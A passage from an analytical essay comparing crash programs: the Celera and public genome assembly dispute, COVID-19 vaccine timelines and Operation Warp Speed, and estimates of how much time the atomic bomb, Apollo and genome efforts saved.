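Celera's 2001 paper presented no assembly made from the company's own reads alone. Its scientists had cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces and fed them to their program with their own reads, which they said would break up any mistakes in the public assembly. In 2002, three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, objected in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that the cutting was too regular. Each piece overlapped the next by exactly half, so a program could easily put the public assembly back together. They tested this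 on chromosome 22, which the project had already finished. Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, repeating the test under conditions they considered more realistic.

The table gives the length of unbroken sequence that each test recovered. Half of the letters lay in stretches at least this long.

| Test | By | Length, letters |
|---|---|---|
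| Chromosome 22 in regular pieces, twofold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 |
| Chromosome 22 in random pieces, twofold | Waterston and colleagues | under 2,000 |
| Chromosome 22 in random pieces, fivefold | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 |
| Regular pieces, allowing mismatches of up to 6% | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 |
| The same, mixed with all the other public data | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 |
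| All the public data in regular pieces | Myers and colleagues | 6,800 |

Myers and colleagues argued that chromosome 22 was a misleading choice, because it is only about 1 percent of the genome and three-quarters of the public data were still rough. Most of the public pieces were just 6,000 to 8,000 letters long, so they held little long-range order. They said that order came from Celera's 27 million paired reads. Half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered groups of more than 3.5 million letters, compared with 270,000 for the public draft.

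Both sides were partly right. Regular pieces do preserve the joins inside the public sequence, and Celera also used public maps to place its groups on the chromosomes. But the public data could not have supplied the long-range order that Celera reported. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the method. John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, had expected Celera's version to be better because it drew on both sets of data. In *The Common Thread* (2002), he recalls his surprise that it seemed no better overall.

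*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) gave better evidence about the method. The group, mostly current and former Celera scientists, had reassembled the company's reads in December 2001 with improved software. The only public sequence they added was 104,000 pairs of reads from the ends of long pieces of DNA. The result contained 92.7 percent of the nearly complete public sequence, and 97 percent was in the same order. The method could therefore produce a good draft of a human genome. But the improved software came 18 months after the White House announcement of June 2000, so the test cannot show that Celera would have had a sequence by then without the public data.

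### Cost and speed since 2003

The institute's estimate of the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022. In 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics advertised a genome for $80, which covers the chemicals but not the machine or the staff. The ABI 3700 read 96 fragments at once, while instruments sold since the mid-2000s read millions and later billions, and this accounts for most of the fall in cost.

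The comparison with 2000 somewhat exaggerates the improvement in the machines. New genomes are cheap partly because laboratories now usually match their reads to the existing human sequence, which was expensive to produce, and look for differences. This lets them skip the assembly that gave both projects so much trouble.

A single genome also takes far less time. A Stanford team set a record of 5 hours and 2 minutes, published in 2022, by spreading one patient's DNA over 48 sequencing cells. In October 2025 Broad Clinical Labs, the drug company Roche and Boston Children's Hospital cut the record to just under four hours. Both teams used instruments that read a strand, or an enlarged copy of it, as it passes through a tiny pore. Most other sequencers add one letter to every fragment in each chemical cycle, so reading 150 letters takes 150 cycles. Buying more of these machines lets a laboratory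 sequence more genomes a day but doesn't shorten each run.

### Reading and understanding

Researchers have been much slower to learn what the DNA letters do than to read them. In June 2000 the public project counted 38,000 predicted genes supported by experiments. Celera's paper listed 26,588 genes with strong evidence and about 12,000 with weaker evidence. Biologists now accept a figure of about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which they reached after years of comparing species and testing individual genes.

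Celera also found 2.1 million places where people's DNA differs by one letter. Fewer than 1 percent of these differences changed a protein, and Celera's scientists called determining which ones mattered an open challenge. To find out, researchers have to alter cells, breed animals or follow patients, which takes weeks to years however quickly a machine reads the DNA.

A sequence is most immediately useful when scientists already know what to do with it, as vaccine designers did when Chinese researchers published the coronavirus's sequence in January 2020. Doctors can now read a sick newborn's genome within a day, but they can act on a variant only if earlier research has tied it to a disease.

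## COVID-19 vaccines and which steps could be shortened, 2020–2021

By 2020 a laboratory could read the genome of a new virus in days. Chinese researchers released the sequence of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 on January 10, and on December 11 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine against it, developed by Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, for emergency use. That took eleven months, while new vaccines usually take about ten years. A week later the FDA authorized a second vaccine, developed by the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

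| Step | Pfizer–BioNTech, 2020 | Days since the step before | Moderna, 2020 | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the virus's sequence | January 10 | | January 10 | |
| Start of first human trial | April 29 | 110 | March 16 | 66 |
| Start of large trial | July 27 | 89 | July 27 | 133 |
| Data cutoff for the application | November 14 | 110 | November 7 | 103 |
| Application to the FDA | November 20 | 6 | November 30 | 23 |
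| Authorization | December 11 | 21 | December 18 | 18 |
| Total | | 336 | | 343 |

Most of the later dates come from two briefing papers the FDA wrote for its outside advisers, one on Pfizer's vaccine (FDA, 2020) and one on Moderna's (FDA, 2020). *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* gives the start date of Pfizer's first trial, and RAPS (2020) gives the date of the first authorization.

Moderna began testing its vaccine in volunteers six weeks before Pfizer, but both companies started their large trials on the same day. Each spent nearly a third of the whole period on that trial. A program that matched the faster company at every step would have taken 282 days, almost eight weeks less, though a few of the days saved come from Moderna applying with a shorter safety record.

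### Designing the vaccine

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of a virus so that it can recognize the real virus. Most COVID-19 developers chose the spike, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines carry messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with the instructions for making the spike, inside tiny particles of fat. The recipient's own cells then make the protein. Scientists can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus.

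*SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how NIH and Moderna designed their vaccine. Within a day of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, they had substituted two of the spike protein's nearly 1,300 amino acids without doing any new experiments. Within five days, Moderna had started making the vaccine to the standard required for human use. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* dates the final vaccine sequence to January 13.

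The team could skip the experiments because it had already done them on other viruses. The spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. The researchers had learned to lock a similar protein in place on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants. Later they found two substitutions that did the same for the spike of the coronavirus that causes MERS, a deadly disease that appeared in 2012. An mRNA vaccine with that design had protected mice from a lethal dose of the MERS virus.

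Manufacturing, animal tests and getting permission to start the trial took up most of the 66 days between the release of the virus's genetic sequence and Moderna's first injection. The vaccine produced an immune response in mice 37 days after that release, according to Columbia University's *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020). An older kind of vaccine, made of purified protein, would have taken much longer, because developing the cells that make the protein typically takes more than a year.

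The mouse studies also had to rule out the danger that the vaccine would make the disease worse, as early vaccines against RSV and measles had done in some children who were later infected. Corbett and her colleagues gave some mice doses too small to protect them fully, then infected them, and found no extra lung damage.

*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, compares American vaccine programs of the 1940s. The flu program produced the country's first licensed flu vaccine in under two years, because scientists had been working on flu since the 1930s. Crash programs against anthrax and other poorly understood germs failed. The paper concludes that such programs can apply new science but rarely generate it. The hydrogen bomb is at least a partial exception.

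### Overlapping the trials

Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 healthy people, phase 2 looks at dose and immune response in up to several hundred, and phase 3 measures protection in a much larger group. Companies usually finish one phase before paying for the next, partly because each costs more than the last and many vaccines fail. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, examined how six companies changed this routine, and D'Souza and colleagues discuss part of the FDA's work.

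| Step | Usual practice | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | Partly alongside them, or replaced by data on similar vaccines |
| Review of phase 2 data before phase 3 | 6 months at one company | 3 weeks at the same company |
| FDA guidance in response to a letter | About a year | 2 weeks in one case |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After most of the trials | During the trials |
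| Gap between doses | Set by the vaccine's design | 3 weeks (Pfizer) or 4 weeks (Moderna) |
| Wait for infections in phase 3 | Until there are enough cases | The same, with more volunteers |
| Safety follow-up before a decision | At least 6 months | About 2 months for the typical volunteer |

All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before they had finished phase 1. Each company first collected safety and antibody data from a small group, so none skipped the early phases. Overlapping the phases meant that stopping after bad results would have cost them more.

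Biology accounted for some of the time before phase 3. Moderna's volunteers took their second dose four weeks after the first, and antibodies took about two more weeks to develop, so the company could not learn much about a full course in under six weeks, about a third of the 133 days between its first injection and its large trial. Raising the dose in steps, recruiting volunteers, preparing hospitals and agreeing on the trial's design took up much of the rest. The federal program that later paid for most of this work began only on May 15, more than four months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

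The gap between doses was the developers' choice, and Janssen, a division of Johnson & Johnson, saved several weeks in its trial by testing a single dose. Pfizer's vaccine was only about 52 percent effective between the first and second doses, although that figure includes the first days after vaccination, before any vaccine could have worked.

### Why a trial waits for infections

Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people and gave half of them the vaccine and the other half an injection of salt water. Neither the volunteers nor the people judging the results knew who had received which. The investigators then waited for people to fall ill. By November 14, among the volunteers who had no earlier infection, 162 in the placebo group had caught COVID-19 and eight in the vaccine group. The vaccine had cut the number of cases by 95 percent.

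Nearly all of the statistical evidence came from the 170 people who fell ill. The volunteers who stayed well mattered mainly because they made the two groups comparable. A trial therefore ends after a set number of cases, whatever the date.

That number follows from a short calculation. Let E be the vaccine's efficacy, the fraction of cases it prevents. If the groups are equal, then for every case in the placebo group there will be 1 − E cases in the vaccine group. The chance that any given case comes from the vaccine group is therefore

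p = (1 − E) / (2 − E).

For a vaccine with 30 percent efficacy, p is 0.41. For one with 60 percent efficacy it is 0.29. The FDA wanted the data to rule out an efficacy of 30 percent or less, and the companies planned for a vaccine that was about 60 percent effective. The problem is then like telling apart two weighted coins, one that lands heads 41 percent of the time and one that does so 29 percent of the time. The standard formula, for a 2.5 percent risk of passing a vaccine with only 30 percent efficacy and a 90 percent chance of passing one with 60 percent, is

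n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is 0.41 and p₁ is 0.29. It gives about 150 cases, and Moderna's plan called for 151.

The number of volunteers does not appear in that formula and affects only how fast the cases arrive. If a trial has N volunteers and each unprotected person has a chance r of falling ill on a given day, it collects (N/2) × r × (2 − E) cases a day. In Pfizer's placebo group r was about 20 in 100,000. The table shows how many days a trial of a vaccine with 95 percent efficacy would need to collect 150 cases, once everyone has had both doses.

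| New cases a day per 100,000 unprotected people | 3,000 volunteers | 30,000 volunteers | 44,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,762 | 476 | 325 |
| 5 | 1,905 | 190 | 130 |
| 20 | 476 | 48 | 32 |
| 60 | 159 | 16 | 11 |

A company can spend more to enroll more volunteers in a vaccine trial. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that Pfizer raised its target from 30,000 to 44,000 after the trial had begun. Money can't raise the infection rate, but a company can run its trial in places where the virus is spreading faster. Pfizer used 152 sites in six countries. A single site in Argentina had about 15 percent of the volunteers in the main analysis but 21 percent of the cases, because people there were catching the virus about one and a half times as fast as the volunteers in the United States.

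The worsening epidemic also sped up the results. Moderna counted cases only from two weeks after the second dose, so none could count before September 7. The trial had 95 cases by November 7 and 196 by November 21, more in two weeks than in the previous two months. More volunteers had passed the two-week mark by then, but the American outbreak was also growing quickly. Cases, hospitalizations and deaths had all risen since late October (Fink, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*). The trial went from 95 to 151 cases in about eight days, which would have taken about five weeks at its earlier average pace.

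Once vaccines were available, it became harder for new trials to accumulate enough observation time. *Efficacy of Messenger RNA–1273 Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Acquisition* reports on a 2021 study of Moderna's vaccine in young adults. Its designers expected 4 percent of unvaccinated people to catch the virus in four months and calculated that they needed 2,565 person-years of observation (one person-year is one person observed for a year). The study collected 214 person-years because it stopped early and many volunteers got vaccinated elsewhere.

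### Two months of safety data

Fewer than 150 cases are enough to show that a vaccine as good as Pfizer's works. If only one of a trial's 20 cases is in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 30 percent or less is already extremely unlikely. The extra cases gave better estimates for older people and for severe illness, but a decision on efficacy alone could have come earlier.

The FDA also required a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second dose, meaning that half of the volunteers had to have been followed for at least that long. This requirement explains the length of Pfizer's trial almost exactly. The typical volunteer got a first dose about 28 days after the trial opened, got a second dose 21 days later, and was then followed for about 61 days. That totals 110 days, the time from the trial's start to its data cutoff. Pfizer met the safety requirement at almost the same time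 as it had enough infections to apply, so shortening either step alone would have saved little time.

The FDA accepted two months of follow-up, instead of the six or more it normally expects for full approval, because most side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Waiting six months would have moved Pfizer's cutoff to the middle of March 2021. Moderna applied with a median of seven weeks of follow-up and sent in the nine-week figures on December 7, while the agency was reviewing its application.

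Waiting longer would not have revealed the rarest side effects, because finding them depends on how many people are vaccinated. With about 19,000 vaccinated volunteers, Pfizer had roughly an 83 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. A 95 percent chance of seeing one that affects one in 100,000 would require vaccinating about 300,000 people. The same statistical limit made it impossible to prove the Saturn V's reliability by launching it. Severe allergic reactions to the Pfizer vaccine occurred at a rate of about 11 per million doses, which health officials could measure only after the public began receiving the vaccine. The trials had also excluded people with a history of such reactions to vaccines.

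### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of its health and defense departments. It aimed to supply 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, ran the science, and General Gustave Perna ran the operations. Robert Kadlec, who helped plan the program, told D'Souza and colleagues that its planners had modeled it on the Manhattan Project.

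Like Groves and Oppenheimer, the two leaders backed several methods at once, choosing six vaccines of three types. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA. Janssen and AstraZeneca put the gene for the spike protein into a harmless cold virus. Novavax and a partnership between Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline used the purified protein itself. Companies had sold protein vaccines for years, but nobody had licensed an mRNA vaccine for any disease.

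Backing different types of vaccine helps because vaccines of the same type tend to fail together. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a model that other economists built from 20 candidates. The four candidates most likely to succeed each had a 28.8 percent chance. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 74.3 percent. But three of the four were made from killed virus, so whatever made one fail might make all three fail, and the chance in the model is 63.1 percent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine's own chance was only 21.6 percent. With all 20 candidates, the chance is 87.3 percent.

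Four of the program's six vaccines won US authorization, far more than odds like these suggest. The model's odds may have been too low. Or the spike may have been an easy target, and vaccines aimed at the same target are likely to succeed or fail together. Protein vaccines had the longest record but were the slowest. Sanofi's had not begun its large trial in January 2021, when Pfizer and Moderna already had authorization.

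The government paid companies in two ways, covering their costs in advance and promising to buy doses if the vaccine worked. Suppose two companies must each spend $1 billion, and one has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. To attract the second company with a reward alone, the government would have to offer $10 billion, and it would have to offer the first company the same. The expected bill is $6 billion, compared with $2 billion for paying both companies' costs. But a company that receives only its costs has less reason to finish the vaccine. Operation Warp Speed used both methods for every company except Pfizer, which turned down development money but signed a purchase contract.

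Most accounts put the program's cost at $18 billion, but two officials who worked on it put it at $26 billion to $30 billion. By one estimate, the pandemic cost the United States $26 billion a day, so even the higher figures equal little more than one day of that cost.

### Factories before results

A drug company normally waits for approval before it builds a large factory, since it may be useless if the vaccine fails. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to prepare for mass production while their trials were still running. By January 2021, five of the six companies had begun manufacturing at commercial scale.

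Manufacturers make an mRNA vaccine by using enzymes to copy a DNA template into mRNA, purifying the mRNA, and mixing it with fats to form particles. This process requires no live virus or vats of growing cells. The same plant or another one then seals the vaccine into sterile vials, a step called fill-finish. Few factories had the equipment for the early steps at the scale needed, and most of the world's existing vaccine capacity was already in use.

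Supply fell well behind the plan. By January 31, 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses to the government, 32 percent of the 200 million due by the end of March and enough for about one American in ten. GAO found shortages at nearly every stage. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies, including the disposable bags that line its reactors, that had once arrived within a week. Fill-finish plants and experienced managers were also scarce.

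The government tried to clear these delays one at a time. It put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders and sped up visas for foreign engineers who could install machines. It also asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control. Like the radar manufacturers of 1942, the vaccine companies needed trained people and special parts more than money.

Rushing the trials made the shortage worse. One company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the smallest effective dose and had chosen one that was likely to work, even if it was higher than necessary. Moderna's dose held 100 micrograms of mRNA and Pfizer's held 30, so the mRNA in one Moderna dose would have been enough for three Pfizer doses. In some later simulations, splitting doses to stretch the supply could have saved lives even if the smaller doses had protected people considerably less well.

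### The wait in poorer countries

The first authorization initially did little for most of the world. In mid-January 2021, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given only 25 doses. COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery, to Ghana, on February 24. By the end of 2021, nearly six in ten people worldwide had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

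Rich countries had signed contracts for most of the early output before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and some governments restricted exports. Health services without special freezers could not easily use the Pfizer vaccine, even if it was donated, because it had to stay between −80 and −60 °C until shortly before use and lasted only five days in a refrigerator. AstraZeneca's lasted six months in a refrigerator.

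More factories would have shortened this delay, because a larger supply would have left less to argue over. Economists cited by D'Souza and colleagues estimated that ample worldwide capacity three months sooner would have been worth $3.4 trillion. They valued each course of vaccine from early capacity at $5,800, compared with the $40 that the United States paid for the most expensive course.

### Proposals for going faster

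The economists' main proposal was to spend more on factories, sooner. They estimated that getting the capacity Operation Warp Speed paid for three months earlier would have been worth $390 billion to the United States, and that doubling that capacity as well would have raised the figure to $560 billion. In 2020, some of them had called for spending $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccines. Each day of the pandemic cost more than the whole program, so the likelihood that much of the money would go to vaccines that failed is a weak objection. A stronger objection is that factories were already competing for the same vials, chemicals and technicians. Extra money in the autumn of 2020 would therefore partly have raised prices, whereas the same money spent in February, or in 2019, could have increased the supply.

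Other critics blamed the FDA. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine on December 2 and gave its first doses on December 8, as News 9 (2020) reported, while the FDA was still preparing for a public meeting of its advisers. The first American doses followed on December 14. The FDA spent the three weeks between application and authorization checking the company's data itself. It also published its analysis and consulted two dozen outside experts on a live broadcast. Ahmed (2020) said no other regulator matched this transparency.

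A faster decision would have sped up delivery of only the doses already in storage, because later doses were shipped as factories made them. Vaccinating several million of the most vulnerable people a week or two earlier would still have saved many lives that winter. The agency's defenders say that a hurried decision might have discouraged people from getting vaccinated, but nobody knows how many.

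A more radical idea was to infect volunteers on purpose. In a challenge trial, researchers give a vaccine or a placebo to a small group of healthy young people and then expose all of them to the virus. If half of the placebo group caught it, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce about 25 infections in the placebo group and one or two in the group given a vaccine as effective as Pfizer's. The results would come about two weeks after exposure, however widely the virus was spreading. In 2020, tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

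The ethical objection to deliberately infecting volunteers was that early in the pandemic doctors had no proven treatment if one fell seriously ill. A practical objection was that researchers would first have had to manufacture a safe stock of the virus and find a dose that infected people reliably. Britain announced funding for this work in October 2020, and the first volunteers received the virus in March 2021, after vaccines were already in use. Eighteen of 34 became infected, and none became seriously ill.

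Even a challenge trial ready in July 2020 would have saved Pfizer little time, because that year's rules still required two months of safety data on thousands of people. It would have been more valuable if the epidemic had faded. At five new cases a day per 100,000 people, a field trial of 30,000 volunteers would have needed more than six months to collect enough cases. Challenge trials are harder to run now that most people have some immunity. Researchers at Oxford could not produce lasting infections in previously infected volunteers, even with much larger doses of the original virus.

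The most ambitious plan is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 group of rich countries endorsed in June 2021. Its goal is to have a vaccine ready for authorization and mass production within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. That would be nearly impossible under the rules of 2020, because the wait between Pfizer's two doses plus two months of follow-up takes 82 days, which leaves 18 for design, manufacturing, early trials, recruitment and review.

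Supporters of this approach therefore want to do much of the work before an outbreak. Corbett and colleagues point out that 24 other families of viruses are known to infect people. Researchers could choose one virus from each family, design a vaccine for it as they had for MERS, and test it in people. A vaccine against a related new virus would then need only a changed sequence, and regulators could rely on the safety record of the earlier version.

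Vaccine developers would also need a quick sign that a new vaccine works, such as a level of antibodies that predicts protection. Pfizer could not identify one from its trial because only eight vaccinated people in the main analysis had fallen ill. Regulators have since accepted antibody measurements in place of large trials for updated COVID-19 vaccines. For an unfamiliar virus, nobody would know what level to look for, so the trial of the first vaccine would probably still have to wait for enough participants to become infected.

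This preparation continues, much of it with money from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund. But in August 2025 the US health department, which had paid for much of the research behind the 2020 vaccines, said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

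## How much time crash programs saved

A historian can estimate how long a goal would have taken without its crash program from rivals who did not fund one, ordinary projects of the same kind, what experts expected at the time, or a model of what would have happened under a different decision. These estimates often differ by a factor of two or more.

### Rival bomb programs

The atomic bomb offers the closest thing to a control group, because five great powers worked on fission during the war but only the United States funded a crash program before the war ended. The table combines Ord's history with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's 2018 interview with the historian David Holloway, *David Holloway’s Interview*.

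| Country | Wartime effort | First bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from October 1939, crash program from September 1942, 125,000 people at its peak | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Stopped in June 1941, resumed slowly from late 1942, 1,000 people at most in early 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Theory and experiments from 1940, then a partner in the American program | 1952 |
| Germany | Secret project from 1939, about 1,000 people | None |
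| Japan | About 100 researchers from 1941 | None |

The small atomic programs in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union produced no bombs during the war, and Germany never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Taken literally, a comparison with them makes the crash program's speed-up infinite. But these programs lacked more than money. Japan and the Soviet Union were short of uranium, and Germany had driven out ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes.

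Every program also got stuck because it lacked an idea that another one had. By Ord's account, the Americans spent two years considering only slow neutrons for a bomb, until the British explained why that would fail. The Soviets assumed that a reactor needed a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows neutrons, until spies sent them better information in 1943. The Germans did not try the efficient arrangement, a lattice of uranium lumps, until February 1945. A country working alone might have lost years to any one of these mistakes.

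Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, used the costs and durations of the American crash program to estimate what a German one could have done. They rule out a uranium bomb, because Germany could not have afforded plants like those at Oak Ridge or protected them from bombers. They consider a few plutonium bombs conceivable, but to change the war, the bombs would have had to be ready by about June 1944, before the Allies landed in Normandy. The Manhattan Project took three years to make its first four bombs, after three years of groundwork that they think a well-funded program could have done much faster. They allow Germany four years in all, so the work would have had to start by about mid-1940.

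German physicists learned only in June 1940, from an American paper, that a reactor would produce the element now called plutonium. The last useful date for starting a plutonium project came soon afterward. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would need about 80 days to make the six kilograms in one bomb. But Germany had far too little uranium for such a reactor. Its factories produced only 13.7 tons of uranium metal during the whole war, while the Americans' test reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tons.

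Ord takes the German threat more seriously, arguing that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Popp and colleagues put the cost of the V-2 at two billion marks and the bomb at two billion dollars. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, the V-2 would have cost 40 percent as much as the bomb, though it was a similar burden on Germany's smaller economy. Germany's nuclear budget for the whole war was about 10 million marks, one two-hundredth of what it spent on the rocket.

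### What spies and captured uranium saved the Soviets

Stalin ordered a small Soviet atomic bomb project in September 1942 and made it a crash program with the highest priority on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The first Soviet test came 48 months later, on August 29, 1949. The American program had taken 34 months from Groves's appointment to its first test. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin notes that no country has since built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

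The Soviets took longer even though they knew a bomb would work and had a detailed description of one to copy. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the program, about five times the American peak, and roughly half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. In 1945 the country did not know where its uranium would come from. Holloway recounts that Soviet physicists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and that Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, thought this saved a year on the first reactor. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, so the program was at least a year and a half late.

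According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. By that estimate, their bomb program would have taken five to six years without spying instead of four, so spying made it 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast. The higher estimate depends mainly on the Soviets having learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the US government published a report on its bomb project. It is plausible because Soviet enrichment plants produced no bomb-grade uranium until 1951. But if the supply of uranium ore limited the program's speed, as Holloway's and Gordin's accounts both suggest, copying a bomb design would have saved less time than learning how to build a reactor with the ore they had.

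### Ordinary projects of the same kind

New vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, and the mumps vaccine, the standard example of a fast one before 2020, took about four. The coronavirus vaccines of 2020 took eleven months, which was about eleven times as fast as a typical vaccine and a little over four times as fast as the mumps vaccine. Both figures overstate the speed-up from the crash program, because ordinary vaccine projects spend long periods waiting for money and some diseases are much harder targets than the coronavirus.

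A fairer comparison keeps the same vaccine and restores the usual delays. Restoring only the six-month review of phase 2 results and six months of safety follow-up would lengthen the eleven months to about 20. Adding the one-year wait for an FDA reply would bring the total to about 32 months. The speed-up is then a factor of 1.8 to 2.9.

Levin and Maas contrast Apollo and the Manhattan Project with large scientific projects that had no military or political urgency. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took about 10 years to build at an average of $475 million a year. LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, took 19 years at less than $33 million a year. Apollo's peak spending, scaled to the 2020 economy, was about 170 times the collider's annual cost, yet Apollo took nearly as long, at eight years. The comparison shows little about the effect of the extra money,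 since landing on the Moon and building an accelerator are different jobs.

The Artemis program is a closer match to Apollo because its goal is nearly the same. If it lands astronauts in 2028 as planned, it will have taken about 11 years, which would make Apollo 1.4 times as fast. Slower funding would tend to lengthen Artemis, while the experience gained from Apollo would tend to shorten it.

For the Human Genome Project, the nearest comparison is its own plan of September 1998, which it beat by 18 months.

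### Forecasts made at the time

Many people forecast when the first atomic bomb would be ready, and the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project includes several of the dates they predicted. The first test took place on July 16, 1945.

| Forecast | Made by | First bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | National Academy of Sciences committee | Not before 1945 | None |
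| July 1941 | British MAUD committee | In about two years | About 24 months too early |
| March 1942 | Vannevar Bush | 1944, if the work was hurried | 7 to 18 months too early |
| December 1942 | Vannevar Bush | First half of 1945, probably not sooner | About two weeks too early |

The 1941 committee was right partly by luck, since its report discussed only a slow-neutron bomb, which would not have worked. Bush's forecasts became more accurate as the work became engineering. These dates don't show how much time the crash program saved, because the optimistic forecasts assumed that the government would hurry.

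The American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb that Gordin collected come closer to showing how long it would have taken without a crash program, because many of the forecasters did not expect Stalin to put it ahead of everything else. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate it would take 15 to 20 years. Hans Bethe and a colleague wrote in 1946 that it would take about five. In September 1948, less than a year before the test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date. The bomb actually took four years, so these forecasts would imply speed-ups from about 1.25 to 5. But the forecasters had also misjudged Soviet engineers, the supply of uranium and the reach of Soviet spies. Gordin also points out that few of them said whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile, so forecasts with the same number could be predicting different things.

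Groves's most useful estimate compares the same job at two speeds. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets would need five years to solve the industrial problems with a major effort, or seven to ten with normal peacetime emphasis. By that estimate, a major effort would be 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Groves underestimated the Soviets, but he knew from experience how much priority had sped up work on his own plants.

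NASA's ten-year plan of 1959, written before the Apollo crash program existed, put a crewed flight to the Moon some time after 1970. The landing came in July 1969, so the program saved at least a year or so. It may have saved more, because the plan gave no latest date for the flight.

The vaccine forecasts came from people who already knew about the emergency effort. In late June 2020, a team led from McGill University surveyed 28 vaccine experts. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the experts considered summer 2021 the best case for a vaccine available to the general public and thought it might take until 2022. Their median estimate was a 40 percent chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020). McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues combined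 expert opinion with a mathematical model in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020) and concluded that the world should prepare for years of other public health measures.

All American adults became eligible for a vaccine in April 2021, a few months before the experts' best case. The experts' error looks much larger if measured by the first authorization, in December 2020, but they were not asked to forecast that date. Because they were already forecasting a crash program, their error is smaller than the time the program saved.

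### Modeling a different decision

The closest comparisons come from changing one decision and recalculating the schedule, and the gains are mostly small. For the uranium bomb, having the design earlier would have saved no time, and having 10 percent more enriched uranium would have saved about two weeks. In Nelson's fighter example, building five prototypes in parallel gives a speed-up of 1.4 over building one. DuPont measured a speed-up of 1.3 from scheduling its maintenance shutdowns better.

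The evidence for the large modeled time savings is weaker. Gregory Benford's claim in Scientific American that centrifuges would have produced the bomb a year sooner assumes that the machines would have worked on schedule, though they had not yet done so.

### Estimates for each program

Each time in the table is counted from the start of the crash program. "Weak" means the comparison involves a different job, a different country or an informal guess.

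| Goal and period | Time taken | Plausible time without the program | Speed-up | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar, October 1940 to first attack, April 1942 | 17 months | 2 to 5 years | 1.4 to 3.5 | First factory-made set for the same task; OSRD's remark that a device normally took "several years" to reach battle | Weak |
| Penicillin, July 1941 to D-Day supplies, June 1944 | 35 months | More than 46 months | More than 1.3 | Germany had a tank process but no plant by May 1945 | Weak |
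| Atomic bomb, September 1942 to July 1945 | 34 months | 4 to 10 years | 1.4 to 3.5 | Groves's ratio; Levin and Maas's rough "decade-plus" | Weak |
| Hydrogen bomb, January 1950 to November 1952 | 33 months | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on when someone would have had the idea | None |
| Moon landing, May 1961 to July 1969 | 98 months | 10 years or more | 1.2 or more | NASA's 1959 plan; Artemis | Weak |
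| Draft human genome, May 1998 to June 2000 | 25 months | 37 to 43 months | 1.5 to 1.7 | The project's own 1998 plan; Celera's likely effect | Moderate |
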